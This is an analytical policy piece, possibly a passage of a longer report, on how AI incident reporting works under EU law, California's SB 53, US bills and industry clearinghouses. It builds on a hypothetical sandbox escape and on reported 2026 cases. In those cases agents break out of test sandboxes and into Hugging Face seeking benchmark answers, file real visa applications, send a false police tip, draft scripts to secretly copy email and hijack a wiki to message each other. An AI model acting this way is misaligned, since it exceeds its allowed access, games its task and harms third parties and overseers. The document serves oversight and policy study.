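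The AI Office can enforce these duties after August 2026. Hill (2025) reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the rules, which took effect in August 2025, would become enforceable after one year for new models and after two years for existing ones. Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models, as a Commission text on EUR-Lex confirms. The Act as adopted in 2024 capped those fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

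Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred, normally within 15 days. The deadline is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*. This is the Act's clearest duty to pass incident information on. The authorities must also take appropriate measures within seven days. Neither duty includes notifying other developers.

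The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems. The rules for those in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Article 73 was due to start in August 2026, but it will probably have little practical effect until the rules on high-risk systems apply.

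The amendment also gave the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the Office will receive serious-incident reports directly. This could be an improvement, because the Office is now well placed to read the largest companies' reports together, which Schwab and colleagues found nobody was doing.

The AI Office handles reports under the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the Act. The Code's introductory principles recognise the importance of working with the Office to foster collaboration among developers, researchers and regulators, and they mention agreements to share information about risks. This gives the Office some encouragement to share lessons from the reports with other developers, with identifying details removed, but the Code doesn't require it to do so or set a deadline.

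### China and other countries

China's general cybersecurity rules probably apply to AI developers. Its national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, cover "network operators", a term broad enough to include a company that offers an AI model online. Ordinary operators must report the more serious incidents to the provincial internet regulator within four hours, a much shorter deadline than the American or European ones. But the measures concern damage to networks, systems and data, so they fit a successful attack on a developer's servers better than a model's harmless escape from a test.

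Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* used public information up to 31 August 2026 to assess 24 countries, and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found an evident gap in the exchange of risk information across borders, which would matter if B were in a different country from A.

### Bills in Congress

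The most developed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats. LegiScan lists it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it on 23 July. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and require developers to report critical safety incidents to that official within 72 hours. The maximum penalty of $1 million would apply separately to each day of a continuing violation, so a developer that reported 30 days late could owe up to $30 million.

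The reports would be confidential and available only to people who need to know. State attorneys general could opt in to receive them, and from 2028 Congress and the President would get an anonymised yearly summary. More officials would therefore see A's report than under SB 53, but A's competitors still would not see it.

The bill would also largely replace the state laws, giving companies a single set of rules. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for incident reporting and other subjects. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the targets of this provision. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would also override some state laws. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had called the override wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

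A second House bill, Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would give developers seven days to report an incident to the Commerce Secretary, and less when serious harm is imminent or under way. It would require more than California does, including disclosure of any known vulnerability or safeguard failure. The Secretary would inform congressional leaders and could share the information with other agencies.

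Moran's bill has the strongest safe harbour of the American proposals. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. This should make a company's lawyers more willing to send a frank account. The bill would also let agencies use the information to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to public safety or national security. The Commerce Department could arguably use this provision to warn B about the sandbox, but the bill would not require it to do so.

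Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would instead make reporting voluntary. Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academics could report confirmed or suspected incidents to NIST, the standards agency. NIST would publish suitable cases in a public database, removing the names of those affected unless they agreed to be named. It would have to identify the causes of these incidents, whether in the AI system, its deployment or its operation.

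This system comes closest of all those in the table to what B needs, because it is designed to make causes public, but it depends on A choosing to report. NIST would have a year after enactment to set up the database, would give priority to severe incidents and widely used systems, and would have to consult the developer before publishing a safety incident. The bill sets no deadline for publication. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) page records the bill's introduction on 21 July and lists no co-sponsors.

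Warner's bill does include one channel from government to developers, a pilot programme in which the National Security Agency would give intelligence about foreign threats to AI companies that serve federal agencies. The drafters were evidently willing to have officials warn competing companies about hostile states. A similar channel for accidents would have the same basic arrangement, but it would be harder to design because it would have to handle a rival's embarrassing secrets.

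S. 5601 would require some military suppliers to tell the Defense Department within 72 hours about anything that poses an acute national security risk. The Department would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees of both chambers. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the bill on 29 September 2026, and it went to the Senate Armed Services Committee (The Vanguard USA, 2026). It would cover companies that have or seek at least $100 million in Defense Department AI contracts and that have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or that use a model from such a company. If A and B were both suppliers, the Pentagon could know about A's escape while B kept running agents for the Pentagon in the same faulty sandbox.

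### Following A's report through California

Suppose A's engineer discovers the escape on Thursday 3 December 2026 and the escape counts as a critical safety incident. Nobody is in danger, so A has until Friday 18 December to file. That day, A truthfully tells the Office of Emergency Services that several agents left a test environment through a badly configured connection and caused no known harm. The report does not name the sandbox software, and the statute's list of required contents does not include it.

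By then B has been exposed for another 15 days. The Office reviews the report and can forward it to the federal government. If the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal cyber defence agency, learned which package was at fault, it could alert the package's users, and B might hear within days. But the Office would first have to decide to forward the report, and someone would have to ask A for the package's name, which the report omits.

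Otherwise B must wait for the yearly summary. The first is due from 1 January 2027, so A's incident might appear in it if the Office works quickly. If not, it would probably appear in the next one, about a year later. Either way, an aggregated summary might give only the number of incidents in which agents left test environments. The Office must leave out information that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity, so it could hardly describe the faulty setting until B and C, who don't know about the fault, had fixed it.

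### Following A's report through the EU

Suppose that A has signed the Code of Practice and that the escape counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. A's first report is due at the AI Office by Tuesday 8 December, ten days before California's deadline. The report must describe the chain of events, so it should at least mention the badly configured connection. It must also include any action A recommends to the authorities. A could use this requirement to ask the Office to warn other users of the sandbox, which is probably the best way in either system for a developer to alert its rivals.

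The root cause analysis can come later. If the incident counts as resolved on the evening the engineer closes the gap, the final report is due by 1 February 2027. By then the AI Office should have everything B needs: the route the agents took, the safeguard that failed and the correction.

Neither the Code nor Article 55 sets a deadline for telling B any of this. The AI Office might contact B informally, publish general advice on test environments, or keep the report in a confidential file. B may also be sending the Office regular documents about its own safety measures, and the officials who read them could notice that it uses the same sandbox. Even then, they would have to decide how much they could tell B without revealing A's confidential information. A could also telephone B on the Thursday evening, which neither SB 53 nor the Code requires or forbids.

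## Which events should trigger the duty?

A's reports to California and the EU depended on the assumption that its escape was the kind of event the two laws cover. California's law, SB 53, almost certainly would not cover it. State officials concluded that even the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, fell below the law's reporting threshold. OpenAI still notified EU authorities about that incident.

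### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well they find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents ran mainly on an unreleased research model, and OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off. An agent got from the sandbox to an outside computer and from there into Hugging Face, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, which summarises the platform's technical reconstruction. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agent had inferred that the platform might hold ExploitGym's reference solutions, and went looking for them instead of solving its assigned problem.

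The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. The agent used two flaws in the software Hugging Face uses to process datasets. One exposed local files, including credentials, and the other let the agent run its own code on a production machine. The agent was active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The only customer content it reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, CyberGym.

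Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, as Lau, Frame and colleagues recount in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, and announced on 21 July that its own agents were responsible. In the five days between the two announcements, other developers could read that Hugging Face had been attacked but had no particular reason to check their own test sandboxes.

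### The incident under California's definition

*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The table paraphrases each one and applies it to the break-in.

| Kind of critical safety incident | Does the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No. Nobody died or suffered an injury |
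| Harm resulting from the materialisation of a "catastrophic risk" | No. The harm was far too small |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A frontier model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

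A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or the equivalent of certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The agents' conduct at Hugging Face fits the description of a cyberattack, and probably of evading control, and falls short of the definition only in the scale of the harm.

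The fourth kind is the only one that doesn't require anyone to suffer harm. ExploitGym tests whether agents can exploit software, and OpenAI did not design it to make them deceive OpenAI, so the exception for evaluations might not apply. But breaking out of a sandbox is not necessarily deception. The episode would also have to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". An agent that attacks a company on its own initiative is some evidence of that, but the statute has no test for how much evidence is enough, and the developer makes the first judgement.

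California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold, as Pho reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The law's wording leaves them little room to conclude otherwise for the first three kinds of incident.

The requirement of death or injury was a late addition. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, changes to the bill narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* reports that the words "death or bodily injury" were added to the categories on model weights and loss of control. Without those words, the third category would have covered any loss of control of a frontier model, including the break-in and probably A's escape. A 2025 press release on the California State Senate's website described the reporting duty in these broader terms, giving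 major cyberattacks and loss of model control as examples.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, calls the narrower law a mistake. He says Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, an earlier Wiener bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the California Legislature's text, that bill would have required developers to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident". The definition covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request. Nobody had to be hurt first, so the break-in would very likely have qualified. Wiener is right about this case, although amendments to SB 53 added the words that excluded it.

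### The incident under the EU's definition

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain kinds of harm. DLA Piper (2025) sets out the definition in an alert on the Commission's draft guidance. There are four kinds:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
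- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The break-in does not clearly fit any of them. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face recovered. Theft of personal data might have counted, because EU data protection law protects a fundamental right, but the five datasets seem to have held benchmark material. Whether stolen credentials and a few days of intrusion amount to "serious harm to property" is debatable. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) interprets the definition for high-risk systems but expressly excludes the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models.

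The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, fits the incident much better because its category of serious cybersecurity breaches does not require death or injury. This is the most likely reason OpenAI notified EU authorities, as GovAI notes it did, when it had no duty to tell California.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* confirms that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company could also notify out of caution, without accepting that the event qualified. OpenAI might even have had grounds not to report. The Act as adopted in 2024 exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the main model in this incident was unreleased. It is arguable whether that exemption still applies once a test has reached somebody else's servers.

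### Four kinds of trigger

Harm is a poor basis for warnings, although it is the easiest trigger to apply because there is usually a victim and some damage to measure. Whether an escape does harm depends partly on luck, such as what the agents happen to find outside the sandbox. A's agents sent some requests and stopped, while OpenAI's found a way into a company, but B needs to know about a hole in its own sandbox in either case.

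A second trigger is loss of control, whether or not harm follows. Federal agencies adopted this idea in October 2026, in voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the guidance uses the term "super intelligence control incident" for cases where an agent, without being instructed to, does something significant that undermines the limits or safeguards its operator set, even if no one outside the company is affected. The term excludes cases where the primary cause is an attacker directing the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page.

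Anthropic disclosed a good example that month. It had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. No harm-based law would require Anthropic to report this incident, but the report is useful to any developer whose agents practise on copies of real websites. A's escape would probably also count as a control incident, though A could dispute whether a few stray requests were "significant".

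Near misses are a third trigger. The same guidance defines a control near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed an event that fits this definition. After a reset of its context (the text it is working from), an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected that training to resist malicious instructions had contributed. Other developers also train their models to resist such instructions, so they have reason to look for the same behaviour even though the agent copied no email.

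A duty could also start when a developer discovers a dangerous capability or flaw, before any event has occurred. Of the four triggers, only this one would cover the hole if A's engineer had found it by reading a configuration file. It is also the hardest to limit, because ordinary software has many flaws and laboratories test for dangerous capabilities, so many successful tests would produce something to report. A workable version might cover only flaws in tools that other developers also use, and capabilities above a threshold set in advance.

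### What a wider trigger costs

Suppose the large developers together log 1,000 unusual events in a year, and 20 of them matter to other developers because they reveal a shared fault or a new kind of behaviour. The numbers in this table are invented. Each row adds a trigger to those above it.

| Trigger | Reports | Important events caught | Reports nobody can use | Extra unusable reports per extra important event |
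|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 5 | 4 | 1 | n/a |
| Plus loss of control | 40 | 12 | 28 | 3.4 |
| Plus near misses | 200 | 17 | 183 | 31 |
| Plus flaws and capabilities | 800 | 19 | 781 | 299 |

Adding loss of control as a trigger is worthwhile here because it catches eight more important events and produces only 27 more useless reports, or about three per event. Adding near misses catches five more important events but produces 31 useless reports for each.

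The drawback of a wider trigger depends on how many reports the recipient can investigate. Suppose its staff have time for 100 a year. With the loss-of-control trigger, they can read all 40 reports and see all 12 important events. If including near misses raises the total to 200 and the staff choose which to read at random, they will see only about eight or nine of the 17 important events, leaving them worse informed than under the narrower trigger. But if a short form lets them rank reports well enough that 15 of the 17 fall among the 100 they read, they will be better informed.

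The Frontier Model Forum favors narrow triggers essentially because it thinks the first outcome is more likely. It also argues that companies will interpret vague definitions differently, which would make their reports hard to compare. It wants definitions tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm, and written with input from the companies that must report. It adds that a duty to report doesn't give the recipient the capacity to respond.

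Vagueness is a good reason to make triggers precise, but precise triggers need not be narrow. "An agent sent traffic outside its authorised environment" is a broad trigger that an engineer could check against the logs. SB 53's fourth category is narrow but still vague, because it depends on a judgement about catastrophic risk. The Forum also published its brief in May 2026, when it was easier to assume that voluntary channels would reveal near misses.

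GovAI drew the opposite lesson in a September brief, which recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. GovAI warns that future incidents could reveal important safety failures without triggering any duty to report them. The break-in supports this warning, since OpenAI had no duty to report it to California. The break-in is weaker evidence for including every near miss, because a loss-of-control trigger alone would have covered it.

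A reasonable compromise would be to require an individual report for every loss of control that reaches a system outside the developer's test environment, and a brief monthly log of near misses. A separate rule could require developers to warn the maintainers and users of a shared tool directly about flaws in it. This would keep the number of full reports manageable, and B would learn about the flaw even if no agent had exploited it.

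### When the clock starts

The reporting deadline can run from when the event occurs, when the developer detects something odd, when it reasonably suspects its model was involved, or when it confirms that involvement. Laws that set the same number of days can therefore produce very different deadlines.

In the Hugging Face case, the recorded actions began on 9 July, OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July, and it had publicly confirmed its responsibility by 21 July. Its first reasonable suspicion presumably arose between 19 and 21 July. A five-day period starting at occurrence would have ended on 14 July, before OpenAI detected the activity. A period starting at detection would have ended on 24 July, and one starting at public confirmation would have ended on 26 July.

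The longest delay, about ten days, was between occurrence and detection. Choosing suspicion or confirmation as the trigger would have changed the deadline by two days at most. Hoefer describes a more extreme case, in which an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Anthropic acted fairly quickly once it knew, but the police still complained that it took roughly two months to detect and report the tip.

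A clock that starts at detection does not count that kind of delay. It could instead start when a developer knew or should have known of the incident. American health-privacy rules do this by treating a data breach as discovered on the day reasonable diligence would have revealed it. A's engineer found the escape on Thursday, but if a competent log review would have shown it on Monday, A's time would run from Monday. This removes some of the advantage of not looking, but it invites disputes over what counts as competent monitoring of AI agents, for which there is little settled practice.

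SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers "the critical safety incident". The wording doesn't make clear whether the developer must discover only the event or also that it meets the definition. A company could know all the facts of an escape, spend three weeks deciding whether they demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, and claim that the 15 days had not begun. The EU Code and the Illinois law avoid much of this problem by starting the period at reasonable suspicion or belief. This produces some false alarms, but a developer can easily withdraw a mistaken two-line notice.

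In another case, OpenAI filed an EU incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but would not give its date. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay".

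### Proposed changes to SB 53

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August 2026, a month after admitting responsibility for the break-in. OpenAI was the first major laboratory to call for changes to the law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI has separately said the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour.

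OpenAI's definition of a serious incident covers behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. The word "could" means that failed attempts count, but the definition is otherwise narrow. The break-in at Hugging Face fits it almost perfectly. The visa applications and the false police tip do not, because in both cases the model used a public form and took nothing confidential. An agent that takes over its own developer's computers also falls outside the definition, because no third party is involved. A's escape would qualify only if the stray requests could have broken into a third party's systems.

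The request to cover training and evaluation addresses a real uncertainty, but it would not have been enough by itself to make the break-in reportable. Under SB 53, developers already have to state whether an incident involved internal use of a model, so its drafters expected some reports from inside laboratories. The break-in was excluded mainly because the law requires death, injury or enormous loss. OpenAI's new definition would change that, at least for attacks on other companies.

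In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, include expanding incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026) and cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The shorter deadline would not affect an event like the break-in unless the definition of a critical safety incident also changed.

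None of these changes had become law by 5 December 2026. State legislators could not propose new bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will move quickly to put "full incident reporting" into law, but Wiener has won a seat in Congress, so he will not be in the state legislature to sponsor the bill.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The review covers "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "critical safety incident".

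The Office of Emergency Services has one way to widen the trigger without new legislation. It can designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and developers may then choose to follow those standards instead. If the October guidance qualified, any developer that chose it and then failed to report a control incident would violate California law. But a developer in A's position, which currently doesn't have to report the escape to California, would have little reason to choose it.

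## Through which channels and in what format should reports travel?

A's engineer can warn laboratories B and C in four ways. She can contact them directly, report to an industry clearinghouse, tell a government body that passes warnings on, or publish what happened.

| Route | Speed | Confidentiality | Reach | Who can suppress the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contact | Hours, if A knows whom to call | High | Only the laboratories A thinks of | A |
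| Industry clearinghouse | Days | High, if members keep to the rules | Members | A, or whoever runs the clearinghouse |
| Government body | Days to months | Legal protection, though agencies may share the report among themselves | Potentially every exposed developer in the country | A, or the officials |
| Public disclosure | Immediate once published, but often after legal review | None | Everyone, including attackers | A, unless a victim publishes first |

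Developer A can suppress its own report on any channel by not sending it. Using an intermediary adds a second party that can delay the report, but the intermediary may also know of exposed developers that A hasn't considered.

### Direct contact and publication

Direct contact works well only if the sender knows whom to contact. After an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. A public mailbox is a poor place to send an urgent warning, though the choice of mailbox explains little of the delay, since OpenAI had identified the breach in August. A shared list of staffed security contacts at the large laboratories would cost very little, but it wouldn't help a small developer that wasn't on it.

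OpenAI now promises to contact affected organisations as soon as it is confident an incident has occurred, though it has set no deadline. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said some recipients want a deep analysis first, while others want to hear as soon as OpenAI knows.

A should also tell the volunteers who maintain the sandbox software, and it could follow ordinary security practice in doing so. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, OpenAI reports flaws in other people's software privately, by security email or a private report on the code-sharing site GitHub, and avoids public trackers by default. In certain circumstances it may also tell appropriate third parties without the maintainer's consent, which matters if a maintainer ignores the report. OpenAI's disclosure team also checks whether OpenAI itself uses the affected product, and A would want B and C to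 make the same check.

Publication reaches everyone, including C if C belongs to no group. But it also tells attackers about the vulnerability, so it makes more sense for A to publish last, after B has fixed it. Developers would get little help from the federal government in publishing reports. The Trump administration's AI framework has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release, according to sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

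### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The most developed plan for an industry reporting channel is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the Open Secure AI Alliance published as a draft on 4 August 2026. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. The draft invites AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part. Government agencies could join as "non-controlling observers", according to the draft text quoted in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

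Members would report an incident if an AI system did any of the following:

- accessed or exploited a third party's system without authorisation;
- breached confidential information;
- kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that the activity was unauthorised.

They would also report certain near misses. A developer couldn't avoid reporting by saying it thought the test was isolated, because "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". That excuse is common, since several of the summer's incidents began in test environments that developers wrongly believed were isolated.

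The next table applies the draft's timetable to A, assuming that each period starts when the engineer finds the escape on Thursday 3 December.

| Step | Deadline in the draft | A's date |
|---|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible | 3 December |
| Send a confidential first report to SAFE | Four business days | 9 December |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | 30 days | 2 January |
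| Give an update on repairs | 90 days | 3 March |

Cybersecurity Dive adds a 72-hour deadline for telling customers about a "credible" data exposure. It also quotes a condition that makes the 30-day report "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". A cautious lawyer could probably delay most reports by citing one of these constraints.

Members would have to preserve evidence, including prompts, traces of what the agent did, its calls to software tools, and its identities, permissions and credentials. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the harness, the software through which an agent acts, to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison works well for what the logs contain, but air accident investigators take possession of the recorder, whereas a member's logs stay on its own servers.

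SAFE would analyse the reports for recurring failures. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says SAFE could then publish reusable tests, detection rules and reference configurations. B more or less needs a reference configuration for the sandbox. The draft is less clear about whether B would get an early warning. "Affected organisations" certainly includes the owners of the computers that A's agents contacted, but it may not cover B, which has the same vulnerability but has not yet had an incident. Changing the phrase to "affected or exposed organisations" would include B.

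SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) lists BlackRock, Intel and Visa among the alliance's members. Microsoft and Mistral are also members, so SAFE would reach at least one large developer outside the Frontier Model Forum's channel. But in October, Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were still not on the alliance's list. Without those four companies, a clearinghouse for agent incidents would miss many of them.

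Their reasons for staying out aren't public. The alliance campaigns for open AI models, and Nvidia's Mark Weatherford said the company wanted to "get ahead of the conversation" about regulation, which may put off laboratories that sell closed models. Asked whether members would share with rivals, Weatherford conceded that some would always wonder whether it was best for their company. SAFE also has no formal safe harbour. Axios reports that its backers are relying on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing threat intelligence, but companies that share such intelligence are usually reporting an attacker's misconduct rather than their own.

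SAFE was still a draft in September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance listed it as a current request for comments on its page *AI security has to be built in the open*. There is no public sign that it had begun taking reports by 5 December.

### Other clearinghouses

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is a body through which companies in one industry, such as banking, warn one another about threats. The US government's AI Action Plan proposed one for AI in July 2025, led by the Department of Homeland Security. The proposal was mainly about security threats to critical infrastructure, so the centre would suit a warning about hackers poisoning training data better than A's report of a problem with its own agents.

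In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among AI security priorities, but only sixth for cost-effectiveness. A clearinghouse needs staff, secure systems and the trust of competing developers before it produces anything.

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) argues for a central body from the researcher's side. Outside researchers who find a flaw in one company's model often tell only that company, although the same flaw affects others. A central body could sort the reports and send each one to every developer concerned. To pass on A's warning, it would need to know who uses the sandbox software. Members could each give it a confidential list of the tools they run, so that it could warn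 B without A learning that B was exposed. These lists would be valuable to an attacker, so the central body would have to guard them well.

The White House already runs a clearinghouse for software flaws, called Gold Eagle. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026, and by July it had begun to take in vulnerabilities and rank them by urgency (White House, 2026). It is meant to use frontier AI, reduce duplicate scanning, and send fixes to defenders in government and business. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily (Inside Privacy, *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*).

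Gold Eagle could handle the hole in the sandbox, which is a software flaw with a fix, but it has no obvious place for a report about how the agents behaved. It is also unclear whether A could use the system. McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* notes that it is not open to the public and may be limited to government and critical infrastructure. Any clearinghouse close to the security services raises a further worry. The National Security Agency (NSA), which the Treasury had to consult in setting up Gold Eagle, also gathers intelligence, sometimes through unfixed flaws. Its officials could therefore have a reason to keep a flaw quiet, although there is no public evidence that this has happened with Gold Eagle.

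Australia's government is drafting standards that would require a company whose AI agent goes rogue to tell both the victim and the national cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). This is a sensible safeguard because neither recipient could suppress the report alone. Sending a third copy to exposed developers would complete it.

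### What a report should contain

B would learn very little from the four items SB 53 requires. The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, is much fuller, with 29 criteria in eight groups: basic facts about the incident, the harm, the people affected, the economic context, the data, the model, the task and output, and anything else relevant.

| Information | SB 53 | OECD framework | Use to B |
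|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Required | Included | Helps B search its logs |
| Why the event qualifies | Required | Type and severity of harm | None |
| Short description | Required | Included | Depends on the detail |
| Whether the model was in internal use | Required | No separate group | Slight |
| People and sectors affected | Not required | Included | None |
| Model type, task and degree of automation | Not required | Included | Useful if the cause is the model's behaviour |
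| Software version and faulty setting | Not required | No separate group | Essential |
| Traces to look for in logs | Not required | No separate group | Essential |
| The fix, and a way to test it | Not required | No separate group | Essential |

The OECD's fields suit officials who want to compare incidents across countries, but B has to find out whether it has the same fault, whether its own agents have already used it, and what to change. A could answer all of this in the free-text parts of either form, but people often leave out information when a form has no specific field for it.

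Some incidents can't be fixed by changing a setting. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that agent failures are often behavioural and don't happen every time, so there is no patch to issue. For these incidents, B would need to know the task, the agent's tools and permissions, any training that might have contributed, and how often the behaviour appeared.

B can't know how many runs it needs to check for a behaviour unless A reports how often it occurs. Suppose an agent copies private email in one run out of 200. If B tries the same task 20 times, its chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is 1 − (199/200)²⁰, or about 10%, so B would probably conclude that its model was fine. It would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance.

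### One incident in three messages

A can't answer every question on Thursday evening, but it shouldn't wait to report until it can. These three messages show how it might report in stages. The case is fictional, including the sandbox software, CrateBox.

A sends the first notice at 7 p.m. on Thursday 3 December to B, C, a clearinghouse and the CrateBox maintainers:

> If you run AI agents in CrateBox 4, change the package proxy from "open" to "allowlist" tonight. The default setting lets agents reach the internet, and ours did so last weekend. We know of no damage but are still checking. Please share this only with people who need it to make the change. We will send the next update on Monday.

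The technical update follows on Monday 7 December:

> We are correcting our earlier report. Only versions 4.2 to 4.4 have the fault. Seven of our agents sent 212 requests to nine outside computers on 28 and 29 November. You can check your own systems by searching the proxy log for any address that is not a package server. Changing the setting blocked the route in all 50 of our tests. We have reached the owners of eight of the nine computers. We do not yet know why the agents used the route.

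The final lessons come on Friday 15 January:

> CrateBox changed its default in version 4.2, and we upgraded without repeating our containment tests. Those tests covered only direct connections, so they would have missed the proxy anyway. Agents used the open proxy in 11 of 200 repeat runs on an isolated copy, each time after failing to install a missing package. Nobody was reading alerts at the weekend. We now test every outgoing route after each upgrade, and a single request to an unlisted address stops all agents. The maintainers released a safe default on 14 December. You may publish this message.

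The first notice lists the wrong versions, so a few users change a setting unnecessarily, but waiting until Monday to get the versions right could have delayed B by a weekend. A's lawyers will like the third message least, because in it A admits skipping its tests, but it is the only message that would help a laboratory that has never used CrateBox.

None of the messages describes A's model. They leave out the prompts and the full logs too, which A would keep for an investigator.

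### Who may see what

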